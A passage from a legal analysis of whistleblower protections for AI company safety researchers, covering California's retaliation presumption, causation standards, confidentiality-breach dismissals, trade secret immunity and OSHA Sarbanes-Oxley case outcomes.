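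The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), an analysis of the bill, says in its more detailed passages that the presumption requires the employer only to produce evidence of a legitimate reason, after which the employee must again show that the reason is a pretext. The bill's author, however, said that the employer would have to prove the reason. If the analysis is right, the presumption does little more than get an employee past the first step of *McDonnell Douglas*. The researcher's company could rebut it by producing her emails.

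The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that courts already consider timing and sometimes have good reason to discount it. For example, a company that promoted an employee a month after her complaint and dismissed her a month after that probably did not dismiss her for complaining. The objection is fair in this example, but the employer could use the promotion as evidence to rebut the presumption.

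It is unclear which whistleblowers can use the presumption. The National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) lists section 1102.5 among the sections the presumption covers, and the Senate committee wrote that section 1102.5 already had one, but the section's text contains no such presumption. The legislature put it in section 98.6, a general ban on punishing employees for using their rights, and in the state's equal pay law. Whistleblowers can probably still use it through section 98.6, which protects conduct described in the Labor Code chapter that contains section 1102.5.

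Section 98.6 does not mention Chapter 5.1, the new chapter that contains SB 53's whistleblower provisions, so a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk but no violation of law probably can't rely on the presumption. Her best counterargument is that section 98.6 also forbids punishing someone for exercising "any rights afforded them". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a California appeals court took this phrase to mean rights under the Labor Code, which now includes SB 53's whistleblower rights. The company would answer that the Legislature copied SB 53's burden of proof from section 1102.6 and could easily have added a presumption, but did not. No court appears to have decided the question.

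An employee who can choose how to frame her report would be safer describing a violation as well as a danger. If a large developer had promised in its published safety framework to run the test that the researcher's team skipped, skipping it would itself violate SB 53. She could then sue under section 1102.5 and argue for the presumption. But losing the presumption would not weaken a contributing-factor case much, because a gap of 30 days would still be evidence that her report contributed.

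### When the standard decides the case

Under the but-for rule, the researcher lost because there was a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Whether she wins under the contributing-factor rule depends on one more number.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 40 percent chance that an employee would have kept her job if she hadn't reported a safety concern, a 30 percent chance that her report contributed to her dismissal but the company would have dismissed her anyway, and a 30 percent chance that the report played no part. The chance that it contributed is 70 percent, so she passes the first step. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and the chance of that is 60 percent. Courts don't attach a percentage to this standard, but lawyers often put it at around 75 percent. On that assumption, the company fails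 to meet its burden and she wins.

Now suppose the chance that her report made the difference is still 40 percent, but the chance that it played a part without making the difference is only 5 percent. The chance that she would have been dismissed anyway is still 60 percent, but the chance that the report contributed falls to 45 percent, so she loses at the first step and the company doesn't have to prove anything. Evidence of her managers' anger can therefore help her even if it can't show that they would otherwise have kept her.

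The table compares the three rules for an employee who can show that her report played a substantial part in her dismissal. Each percentage is the chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway.

| Rule | What the employee must prove | What the employer must prove | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause, as in *Nassar* | She would have kept her job without the report | Nothing, though it must give a reason | Employee wins | Employer wins | Employer wins |
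| *Mt. Healthy* | The report was a substantial or motivating factor | Same decision, by a preponderance | Employee wins | Employer wins | Employer wins |
| Contributing factor | The report played some part | Same action, by clear and convincing evidence | Employee wins | Employee wins | Employer wins |

The higher standard therefore changes the result in cases between about 50 and 75 percent, or between about 50 and 70 percent if the judge treats clear and convincing evidence as 70 percent. Below 50 percent, an employee who can prove contribution would have won under any of the rules, and above 75 percent the employer wins under all of them. The standard also doesn't help an employee whose report no statute covers, or whose managers did not know about the report.

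Nobody knows how many real cases fall within the band, but it may include a large share of those at young companies, which have little evidence of how they usually behave. Suppose a company has caught three people sending files to themselves and dismissed all three. With so few cases, the usual statistical methods allow for a true dismissal rate as low as about 30 percent. That uncertainty hurts the employee under a but-for test, because she has to prove that the company would otherwise have kept her, but it hurts the company under the contributing-factor rule. The same is true of deleted chats, unrecorded meetings and anything else that leaves a jury unsure.

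### The objection that the rule protects rule-breakers

Employers object that this rule protects employees who commit misconduct soon after complaining and, as the majority in *Nassar* feared, employees who complain because they expect to be dismissed. The worry is reasonable at an AI company, where almost anyone on a technical team could find a safety concern to report. For example, an engineer who learns that security is reviewing his messages has a good reason to report one right away.

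UBS and its supporters made a version of this argument in *Murray*, saying that innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that an employer can protect itself by proving that it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing. It added that Congress had deliberately given employers less protection than they have under other laws. The first answer is incomplete, because an innocent employer that can show only a 60 percent chance of the same result will lose. The second answer is, in effect, that Congress accepted that risk.

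Still, the engineer who reports on Tuesday is not a very hard case for the company. The company can show from its records that it began reviewing his messages before he reported anything, so his report can't have prompted the review. He must also have reasonably believed what he reported, and he must prove that his report contributed to his dismissal. In a similar example from the Senate Judiciary Committee, a worker is "caught stealing" the day after she asserts her rights, and the employer can fire her without hesitation. Theft is an easy example, but it is harder to say what a company would have done about someone who forwarded two internal files, especially when some of her colleagues had done the same and kept their jobs.

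Cases are harder when the report itself leads the employer to discover misconduct. Michael Koziara, a foreman at the railway BNSF, reported an injury at work, and federal law protects such reports. While investigating the accident, BNSF heard that he had taken railroad ties without permission, and it fired him for theft. The trial judge thought that the injury report had clearly contributed to the firing, since there would have been no investigation without it. In 2016 the Seventh Circuit disagreed. It held that leading to the investigation was not enough, because BNSF had fired him for taking the ties, not for reporting the injury.

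That result makes sense when a company investigates what the employee reported and finds her misconduct in the process. If the researcher's managers checked the logs of the skipped test and found her emails there, they could fairly rely on *Koziara*. But if they told security to search her account because she had reported them, the search itself looks like retaliation. Letting a company rely on whatever it found that way would give it a reason to search the account of anyone who complained.

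Under SB 53, a court can order a company to undo apparent retaliation while a case is pending, but the order does not stop the company from disciplining or dismissing the employee for unrelated conduct.

Employers can do more about this problem than employees can, because they write the rules and keep the disciplinary records. If a company had dismissed 19 of the last 20 people who sent themselves similar files, it could dismiss the researcher the day after her report and still expect to win.

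## When the stated reason is a breach of confidentiality

OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Balesni, Korbak and Wang in 2026 for breaching confidentiality. A company that wants a pretext can easily use this reason, because almost anyone who works on unreleased models has probably broken some rule about information. But a company would also give this reason if a researcher really had disclosed its secrets.

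### Why the accusation is hard to answer

Safety researchers can't do their jobs without handling confidential information. For example, a researcher who warns colleagues that a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read has to describe the design.

Company confidentiality rules are usually broad. At BofI Federal Bank, an online bank in San Diego, employees promised not to use or disclose confidential information "in any manner whatsoever" unless their work required it or the bank had authorized it in writing. The agreement, quoted in the federal court decision *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (S.D. Cal. 2017), defined confidential information as information that is "proprietary and confidential in nature", which barely narrows the term. Under a rule like that, an engineer who emails herself notes to read on the train has probably committed a breach.

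A dismissed employee usually can't see the company's logs. California's consumer privacy law lets employees of large companies request the personal information their employer holds about them, which might include some of those logs, but the law has many exceptions.

Secrecy also makes it hard for the employee to defend herself in public. To show that a file was harmless, she would have to describe it, and the company could call that a second breach. The company can also cite confidentiality to avoid giving details, and sometimes it will be right to do so.

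### What the company is protecting

A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and a company can't get them back once they leak. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards. Leaked safety documents can be dangerous too. A report on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may contain the model's best answers.

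Espionage is also a real threat. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while secretly working for companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The researcher in the earlier examples also sent files to a personal account, and a security team that sees this in a log has good reason to ask questions.

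Trade secret law gives companies another reason to be strict, because it protects only information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A company that ignores small leaks may find it harder to sue over a large one. In the BofI case, Bashant included trade secret protection, customers' privacy and freedom of contract among the legitimate interests behind the bank's agreement.

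None of these interests depends on the employee's motive. A researcher who sends a design to a friend at a safety organization out of real concern has still put it on a computer that the company doesn't control.

### Copying documents to support a report

An employee may need documents to persuade anyone of wrongdoing, but copying them gives her employer a reason to fire her. The New Jersey Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, thought Curtiss-Wright had promoted a man over her because of her sex. She copied 1,800 pages of company records and sued, and her lawyers handed the pages over when the company asked for their evidence. She later copied the man's performance appraisal, which her lawyers used when questioning a witness. The company then fired her for taking documents.

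The New Jersey Supreme Court restored a judgment of more than $10.6 million for Quinlan, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New Jersey Supreme Court answers a document dilemma* (2010). It agreed with the trial judge that the company could lawfully fire her for taking the documents, but not for using the appraisal to pursue her claim. The jury had to decide which of these was the reason the company fired her, and it believed Quinlan. The justices did not want an employer to escape liability by being "clever enough to include the word 'theft' in a termination letter".

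To decide whether such conduct is protected, the court told judges to weigh six factors, together with the purpose of the state's discrimination law.

| Factor | Helps the employee | Helps the employer |
|---|---|---|
| How she got the document | In the ordinary course of her work | By searching where she had no right to look |
| What she did with it | Showed it to a lawyer to assess or pursue a claim | Gave it to coworkers not entitled to see it |
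| What it contained | Nothing especially sensitive | Trade secrets, legally privileged material, or other people's medical or personal data |
| Company policy | No clear policy, or one the company rarely enforced | A clear policy that it routinely enforced |
| Relevance and disruption | Central to her claim | Marginal to her claim, or unduly disruptive to the business |
| Why she copied it | The company might have destroyed it or disputed that it was genuine | Her lawyer could simply have requested it |

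The law firm Proskauer, in *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers with Little Protection* (2010), called the test "murky" and complained that employers could no longer tell when they could discipline someone. Employees can't easily tell when they can be disciplined, either. The third factor will usually favor an AI company, because most documents about an unreleased model contain trade secrets. The fourth may favor the researcher if everyone around her ignores the policy.

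*Quinlan* also does not protect employees from prosecution. Prosecutors said Ivonne Saavedra, a clerk at a New Jersey school board, took 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals, for her own lawsuit. A grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to dismiss the charges but left her free to argue at trial that she had a right to take the records.

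Federal whistleblower law can be more generous. Matthew Vannoy ran the corporate credit card program at Celanese, a chemical company. In 2007 he complained internally that employees were charging expenses without proper records, and he sent the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) 33 confidential documents under its reward program for informants. That autumn he rejected a senior official's expense report. A week later a coworker complained about him, and within days his managers searched his sent email and found that he had sent a file with 1,600 Social Security numbers to an account in his partner's name. Celanese suspended him and later fired him.

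An administrative judge dismissed Vannoy's claim without a hearing because he had broken company policy. The U.S. Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board reversed the dismissal in *Vannoy v. Celanese Corporation* (2011). The board saw a "clear tension" between confidentiality policies and the reward programs, since Congress pays informants for the kind of inside information that such policies cover. It ordered a hearing on whether Vannoy's documents were information of that kind and whether the way he had transferred them was protected. He won in July 2013, according to *SOX Gone Wild* by the law firm Orrick.

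One reason for the different treatment of Quinlan and Vannoy may be that Quinlan already had a lawsuit, so her lawyers could have demanded the records. Someone who tips off an agency can't make the company hand over anything, and the agency may not investigate a tip without evidence.

*Erhart v. BofI* goes furthest in distinguishing between uses of documents. Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank, reported suspected violations to federal regulators in early 2015. He emailed bank files to himself and downloaded others to a USB drive. He also sent his mother a spreadsheet with customers' social security numbers and opened bank documents on his girlfriend's computer. The bank dismissed him that June, and he sued in October. The *New York Times* reported the lawsuit the next day, shares of the bank's holding company fell 30 percent, and within days the bank countersued over the files.

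In 2017 Bashant considered each use separately. She ruled that the bank couldn't enforce its confidentiality agreement against what Erhart had told the government. She thought a jury should decide whether the copying was "reasonably necessary" to support his allegations. Even the email to his mother could be protected if he had reasonably feared that the bank would destroy the evidence. Disclosing confidential information to the press could not be protected, but Erhart denied doing so.

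Bashant took the "reasonably necessary" test from *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a woman who had copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's data after reading only the file names. Bashant also compared two other cases. In the first, an employee of the software company Deltek won after forwarding documents to a home account that she shared with her husband. She forwarded only documents relevant to her fraud reports, and she had reason to fear that colleagues would shred them. The company's general counsel had also told her to gather information. In the second, a McDonnell Douglas employee named O'Day searched his supervisor's desk on the evening he was passed over for promotion, then showed a confidential layoff list to a coworker who was about to lose his job. The Ninth Circuit held that his actions were not protected.

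In 2022 a jury rejected all six of the bank's counterclaims against Erhart and awarded him $1.5 million (Bashant, *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc*, S.D. Cal. 2023). Juries don't explain their verdicts, so this one doesn't establish that all his copying was protected. Erhart had also taken a serious risk by deleting files from his work laptop, which he said he did to make it harder for the bank to follow his trail (*Erhart Order*, S.D. Cal. 2016). Deleting an employer's files is much harder to justify as necessary for a report than copying them.

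The law is unsettled, since Bashant's ruling doesn't bind other judges and *Vannoy* ended with the decision of a single administrative judge. But employees have generally done better when they copied only a few relevant documents they already had access to and gave them only to an agency or a lawyer.

If the two internal files the researcher sent herself showed that her team had skipped the safety test, copying them might be protected, in which case the company couldn't use it as a separate reason to dismiss her. If they were unrelated design notes, these cases don't help her, and she would have to show that the company treated her more harshly than others who had done the same. It is hard to imagine a report that would require copying a model's weights, because test logs would usually prove the same point.

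### Immunity from trade secret claims

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some employees immunity from a different threat, a trade secret lawsuit or prosecution. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding. An employee who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if she files any document containing it under seal.

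Outside safety researchers and journalists are not on the list, probably because an official or a lawyer who receives a secret in confidence will keep it, while a journalist may publish it. That reason is weaker for an evaluator such as METR, which can promise confidentiality, but Congress made no exception for evaluators.

The statute covers disclosures made to an official "directly or indirectly", so an employee might argue that she told METR in order to have it tell the government. The argument is weak if she also wanted METR to use the information in its own research. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a case Bashant relied on. Boeing employees had spoken to a newspaper and argued that press reports may eventually bring information to Congress or regulators. The court replied that Congress had listed the protected recipients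 and could have included the media.

Even a report to the right person may fall outside the immunity, because the employee must suspect a violation of law. A covered employee under SB 53 who tells California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law doesn't seem to qualify. The immunity also doesn't stop a company from dismissing an employee, and its text doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. To challenge a dismissal or defend against a contract claim, the employee needs a whistleblower statute or a public policy argument like Erhart's.

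The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts let the case continue because the record did not yet show what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. An employee who is immune may still have to pay for months of litigation to prove it.

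Companies must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors, or in a policy those agreements refer to. A company that doesn't can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person under the federal act, but it can still sue for its actual losses.

### Evidence found after the dismissal

A company that dismissed someone unlawfully can reduce what it owes if it later discovers misconduct by that employee. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995). Christine McKennon lost her job at a newspaper publisher at 62 and sued for age discrimination. While questioning her under oath, the company learned that she had copied confidential financial documents and shown them to her husband. She said she had wanted protection in case the company tried to fire her because of her age. The lower courts thought her misconduct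 ended her case.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The company could not have fired her for something it didn't yet know about, so the later discovery did not excuse any discrimination. But the discovery could limit her remedy if the company proved that the misconduct was so serious that it would in fact have fired her for that alone. In such cases an employee generally can't get her job back or receive pay for future losses, and her back pay stops on the day the company discovered the misconduct.

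Suppose a company unlawfully dismisses a researcher who earns $400,000 a year, and she wins her case three years later without having found other work. The company would ordinarily owe her $1.2 million in back pay. If it had examined her old laptop three months after dismissing her and found misconduct for which it would have dismissed her anyway, it would owe only $100,000.

Employers therefore have a strong incentive to search the devices and accounts of anyone who sues. The Supreme Court recognized this risk in *McKennon* but thought that judges could deter most abuses by penalizing improper tactics and awarding legal fees. That reasoning was more convincing in 1995 than it is now, when a security team can search years of messages in an afternoon. Suing also tends to reveal any copying, as it did for McKennon, Quinlan and Saavedra, who all had to disclose what they had taken.

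The doctrine doesn't help the employer if the copying was protected, or if the employer would not have fired anyone for it. Deltek tried to use the doctrine against the employee who had forwarded files to her home account. The Labor Department rejected the argument, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision, according to the Southern District of California.

### Searches of personal phones

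Employees have little privacy on a work laptop, especially if the company has warned them that it monitors activity, as Celanese did whenever Vannoy logged on. They have more privacy on their personal phones, which California protects better than most states do.

The California constitution's right to privacy applies to private employers as well as the government. Under *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), a case about drug tests for student athletes, a court asks whether the person reasonably expected privacy and whether the intrusion was serious, then weighs the intrusion against the reasons for it. A company investigating a leak has a serious reason to look for messages about it, but much less reason to read everything else on the phone. California also makes it a crime to knowingly take data from someone's device without permission, so a company generally needs the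 employee's consent.

Section 980 of the Labor Code generally bars employers from requiring or asking employees to hand over "personal social media", which it defines broadly enough to include text messages, instant messages and email. Signal chats would probably count. But an employer may request material it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of employee misconduct, provided it uses the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

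This exception probably covers a focused request in a real leak inquiry, such as one for messages exchanged with a named person in the week before an article appeared. It is less likely to cover a demand to scroll through everything. If a court ever reviewed OpenAI's requests to see the three researchers' phones, the outcome would depend on what the company already suspected and how much it asked to see. The section forbids punishing someone for refusing an unlawful request, but it doesn't clearly settle whether a company can fire someone for refusing a lawful one.

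Consent is a weak safeguard when a security officer asks for it in a meeting that may end in dismissal. The search can also reveal that the employee has been talking to a regulator or a lawyer, and a company that first learns of her report this way might retaliate. An employee who wants to cooperate would be safer asking for the request in writing and having a lawyer pick out the relevant messages.

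### Telling a real breach from a pretext

Investigators of a genuine leak usually start with what leaked, list everyone who had access to it, and narrow the list, while those looking for a pretext start with a person and search until they find something. A dated note written before investigators search any accounts could therefore be strong evidence for either side. It should record what leaked, who could have leaked it, and whose accounts they plan to search.

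Requiring a company to give written reasons for a dismissal makes it harder for the company to substitute better ones later. Some places already require this. In Minnesota, a dismissed employee can request the truthful reason in writing, and the employer has ten working days to provide it. Missouri has a similar law that covers many companies. U.S. federal agencies must usually give civil servants specific written reasons before dismissing them. In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, employees with two years' service can request a written statement of the reasons. California has no such general rule. A company worried about secrecy could identify the file and the date without describing the contents. But a careful lawyer can write a convincing pretext, so written reasons work best alongside the other checks.

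An employer's record of past discipline is harder to fake. In *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), the bank said it had dismissed Erhart because he had not returned from medical leave, and it pointed to its written policies. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict for Erhart partly because the bank had no evidence that it had ever enforced those policies against other employees who did the same.

A company's disciplinary record can still mislead if the company searches only some people. Suppose 200 employees can open a set of design files, and 120 of them have at some point sent one to a personal account. The company searches three critics of the design, finds such emails from two of them and fires both. It can truthfully say it has fired everyone it caught, although 118 others did the same and kept their jobs. A better test would be to run the same search on the work accounts of 20 randomly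 chosen colleagues with access to the files, with the names removed. In this example, it would find about 12 who had also sent files to a personal account. If the company didn't think they should lose their jobs, the emails would be a poor explanation for firing the two critics.

Someone outside the chain of command should make this comparison. At BofI, managers opened Erhart's locked cabinets and found a memo about suspected wrongdoing by the chief executive. The bank then tried to fire Erhart immediately for missing a morning's work, although its policy was to dismiss people after three days of unexplained absence. The chief executive also joined the effort to get Erhart's laptop back. Public companies in the US must already have an audit committee of independent directors with procedures for handling accounting complaints. A similar committee could oversee leak inquiries into people who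 have raised safety concerns. An outside law firm is a less reliable choice if it reports to the executives the employee criticized or expects to defend the company in court.

Written permission to contact outside evaluators could prevent many of these disputes. BofI's agreement already allowed disclosures that the bank had authorized in writing, and the instruction from Deltek's general counsel helped its employee. An AI company could list the evaluators its staff may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the person who decides unclear cases. A disclosure within those limits would not be a breach, so the employee wouldn't need the trade secret immunity. The company would also have a much stronger case against someone who went beyond them. The main danger is that managers could withhold permission from critics or delay it until the information no longer mattered. Someone other than the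 team under evaluation should therefore make the decision, within a fixed time.

Balesni, Korbak and Wang asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. As of early December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have published such rules or publicly committed to the other checks in leak inquiries, though some may use them privately.

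## Outcomes under the financial and securities statutes

Employees rarely win Sarbanes-Oxley complaints before OSHA, even though the statute gives them the contributing-factor rule. From fiscal year 2018 through fiscal year 2023, OSHA resolved 803 of these complaints and found retaliation in nine. Other employees settled or went to court, so more than nine obtained some relief.

### From complaint to decision

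Suppose an accountant at a listed company reports that its revenue figures are false, and a week later, on March 1, the company tells her it is dismissing her. She has 180 days, until August 28, to complain to OSHA. The period runs from the day she learns of the decision, even if she stays on the payroll until May.

OSHA first checks whether the accountant's complaint, taken at face value, describes something the statute forbids. Most complaints don't get past this step. In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints under all its statutes and opened 3,352 cases, though some of the rest belonged with a different agency. If OSHA opens a case, an investigator asks the company for a written response, lets her answer it, and may interview witnesses and review documents. To rule for her, OSHA needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and it can order the company to take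 her back while the case continues.

Either side then has 30 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, a Labor Department official who hears the evidence afresh. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and after that to a federal appeals court. Newer laws have similar deadlines. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) lists the same 180 days to file and 30 days to seek a hearing for employees who report criminal antitrust violations.

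OSHA is supposed to finish its investigation within 60 days. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly's 2007 study of the early results of Sarbanes-Oxley, found that the average investigation under that law took 127 days in fiscal 2005. By early 2020, the average across all of OSHA's statutes was 279 days, according to Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. An audit of the OSHA region that includes California found that 88 percent of investigations overran their deadlines, by an average of 634 days, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *OIG Clears OSHA Office of Misconduct but Documents Major Problems*.

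Investigations may have become faster since then. In fiscal 2025 the average open investigation was 151 days old, down from 187 the year before. But those averages cover only cases still awaiting a decision, so the average finished investigation could have taken considerably longer.

The later stages are slow too. *Whistleblower Protection Program*, a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the judges took about nine months on average in fiscal 2007. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that they had 725 whistleblower and similar labor cases pending at the end of fiscal 2025, about 14 months of work at that year's pace. The Administrative Review Board averaged just under nine months in fiscal 2025. If the accountant's case spent 279 days at OSHA, 14 months with a judge and nine months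 with the board, she would wait about two years and eight months. This estimate is rough because it combines different years and includes cases under other statutes.

She doesn't have to wait that long. If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision 180 days after she complained, and she has not delayed the case in bad faith, she can take it to a federal district court and ask for a jury. The company can't move the case to court. If she complained on April 1, she could go to court on September 28, quite possibly before OSHA had finished investigating. But she would need a lawyer, and a lawsuit can take even longer, as Murray's 14-year case against UBS showed.

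The Labor Department may soon change who investigates Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower complaints. Its 2027 budget request would move Sarbanes-Oxley and 23 other statutes from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with 38 of OSHA's 114 whistleblower positions. OSHA had 145 of these staff in fiscal 2023 and 114 in fiscal 2026. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections* notes that the share of positions being moved roughly matches those statutes' 30 percent share of complaints. The change would therefore not noticeably reduce each investigator's caseload.

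### Why early claims failed

Moberly, a law professor, collected every OSHA decision on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and every decision by the Labor Department's judges through June 2006. Because he had all of these decisions, more than 700, his results don't depend on which ones were published.

OSHA ruled for the employee in 13 of 361 cases (3.6 percent), and the judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5 percent). These rates exclude cases that settled or that employees withdrew. In fiscal 2006, OSHA resolved another 159 cases, and employees won none of them.

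Moberly also recorded why employees lost. The table shows how often each main reason appeared, as a share of the pro-employer decisions that stated a reason. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a decision could give several reasons. Some less common reasons are left out.

| Reason the employee lost | OSHA | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| She filed too late | 19% | 34% |
| The law did not cover her employer | 15% | 29% |
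| The law did not protect her report | 18% | 24% |
| Her report did not contribute to the adverse action | 35% | 22% |
| The employer proved the same-action defense | 12% | 14% |

The first three reasons have nothing to do with motive. Judges relied at least partly on a missed deadline or a limit on the law's coverage in 79 of the 83 cases that employees lost before them. OSHA relied on such grounds in 216 of 324 losses. The contributing-factor rule can't help an employee whose case fails on those grounds, even if her report angered her managers.

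The deadline for filing a complaint was then only 90 days, and officials enforced it strictly. In one case, an employee agreed not to file during settlement talks, and the company agreed not to object if the complaint was late. The judge still dismissed the complaint as late.

Many other employees worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. The statute covered listed companies and their contractors and agents, but did not clearly cover subsidiaries. Some judges let these employees sue at first, but from late 2004 most read the law more narrowly.

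Employees also had trouble showing that they had reported wrongdoing that the law covered. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, and violations of federal law on shareholder fraud. In one case, employees had told their supervisors about faulty interest calculations, late refunds and improper accounting. The judge held that the law did not protect them because they couldn't link the errors to a scheme of intentional fraud. Another judge protected someone who had reported a colleague at American Airlines for using company materials to make sculptures for retiring coworkers, reasoning that the colleague must have used the mail or wires. An employee could hardly have predicted either result. Someone who warns that a product is dangerous without mentioning investors would have trouble fitting her report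 into any of the protected categories.

When they reached the question of motive, OSHA found for the employee in 13 of 121 cases (11 percent), and the judges did so in 56 percent, apparently five cases out of nine. Moberly concludes that OSHA was misapplying a burden of proof meant to favor employees, partly because it lacked resources. That may be right, but nine cases are too few to show much, and an employee who persists as far as a hearing probably has better evidence than most.

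### What changed after 2007

Lawmakers and courts have since removed several of the obstacles Moberly found. In 2010 Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days, as he had recommended, and extended the law to subsidiaries whose finances appear in a listed company's accounts. The next year the Administrative Review Board stopped requiring an employee's report to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the kinds of fraud named in the law. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Officials expected that decision to bring in more complaints, according to National Law Review's *OSHA Sets Record Whistleblower Investigations*.

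Employees' success rate at OSHA did not rise. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) counted 25 successful Sarbanes-Oxley claims and 1,066 dismissals from 2002 to June 2010, a rate of 2.3 percent. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012) found that employees still rarely won. From fiscal 2018 through 2023, OSHA found for employees in nine cases and dismissed 466, a rate of 1.9 percent.

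Employers' lawyers told the Center for Public Integrity that most complaints were weak or concerned ordinary workplace disagreements. Many probably were, since filing is free and people often misjudge why they were fired. But that doesn't easily explain why the rate stayed low after the law became more favorable to employees. Employees with good cases may increasingly settle or move to federal court. Settlements rose from 12 percent of outcomes in Moberly's study to 19 percent in 2018–2023, and another 11 percent of the later cases moved to federal court. Employees also brought fewer complaints. OSHA opened 235 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal 2008 but only 106 in 2023, according to its *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received*.

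### OSHA's latest outcomes by statute

As of May 2026, the latest year on OSHA's statistics page was fiscal 2023. The table gives that year's outcomes under every statute OSHA enforces. A merit finding means that OSHA found reasonable cause to believe the employer had retaliated.

| Statute or subject | Merit finding | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
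| Sarbanes-Oxley | 2 | 17 | 73 | 10 | 12 | 114 |
| Consumer finance | 0 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Money laundering | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Criminal antitrust | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Tax | 2 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 2 | 39 |
| Nuclear power | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Aviation | 2 | 9 | 43 | 12 | 0 | 66 |
| Railroads | 1 | 31 | 110 | 20 | 15 | 177 |
| Trucking | 0 | 83 | 212 | 32 | 6 | 333 |
| Food safety | 1 | 11 | 44 | 13 | 2 | 71 |
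| Environment | 2 | 20 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 56 |
| Workplace safety | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 | 0 | 2,688 |
| All others | 1 | 9 | 35 | 5 | 3 | 53 |
| Total | 23 | 868 | 2,154 | 562 | 42 | 3,649 |

OSHA found merit in well under 1 percent of all cases. Employees settled in 24 percent, and OSHA dismissed 59 percent.

The nuclear and aviation rows contain too few cases to interpret on their own. From 2018 to 2023, OSHA found merit in 2 of 159 nuclear cases and 13 of 484 aviation cases, while employees settled 27 percent of the nuclear cases and 17 percent of the aviation cases. No aviation case moved to court because the aviation statute, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not give employees that option.

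Neither the merit rate nor the settlement rate measures how many of the employees who filed complaints suffered retaliation. Suppose 100 complaints had outcomes like those under Sarbanes-Oxley: one merit finding, 19 settlements, 58 dismissals, 11 withdrawals and 11 moves to court. These figures could result if 40 of the employees had suffered retaliation, of whom one won, 15 settled, 15 had their complaints dismissed because they filed too late or were not covered by the law, seven went to court and two withdrew. They could also result if only ten had suffered retaliation and most of the settlements were small payments to get rid of weak claims.

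OSHA counts settlements as favorable outcomes for employees. By that count, 21 percent of complaints ended favorably in fiscal 2007, nearly all through settlements, and GAO found that even this figure somewhat overstated employees' success. A company may settle a strong claim because it expects to lose, or a weak one because a hearing would cost more. Settlement amounts would help distinguish the two, but Moberly requested them and did not have them when he published.

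Withdrawals are just as hard to interpret. Of the 92 employees in Moberly's study who withdrew their cases from the judges, 45 said they were going to federal court, so they had not given up. At the OSHA stage, 72 percent of those who withdrew gave no reason.

The dismissal of a complaint doesn't show that the employer behaved lawfully, either. The Labor Department's inspector general examined investigations from the year ending in October 2009 under three statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley. Investigators had skipped at least one of eight essential steps in about 80 percent of them, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. In the audit of the California region, the share was 96 percent. Skipping a step doesn't necessarily change the result, but a pretext is usually uncovered only if someone interviews the right colleague or compares the right disciplinary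 files.

### Dodd-Frank and the duty to tell the SEC

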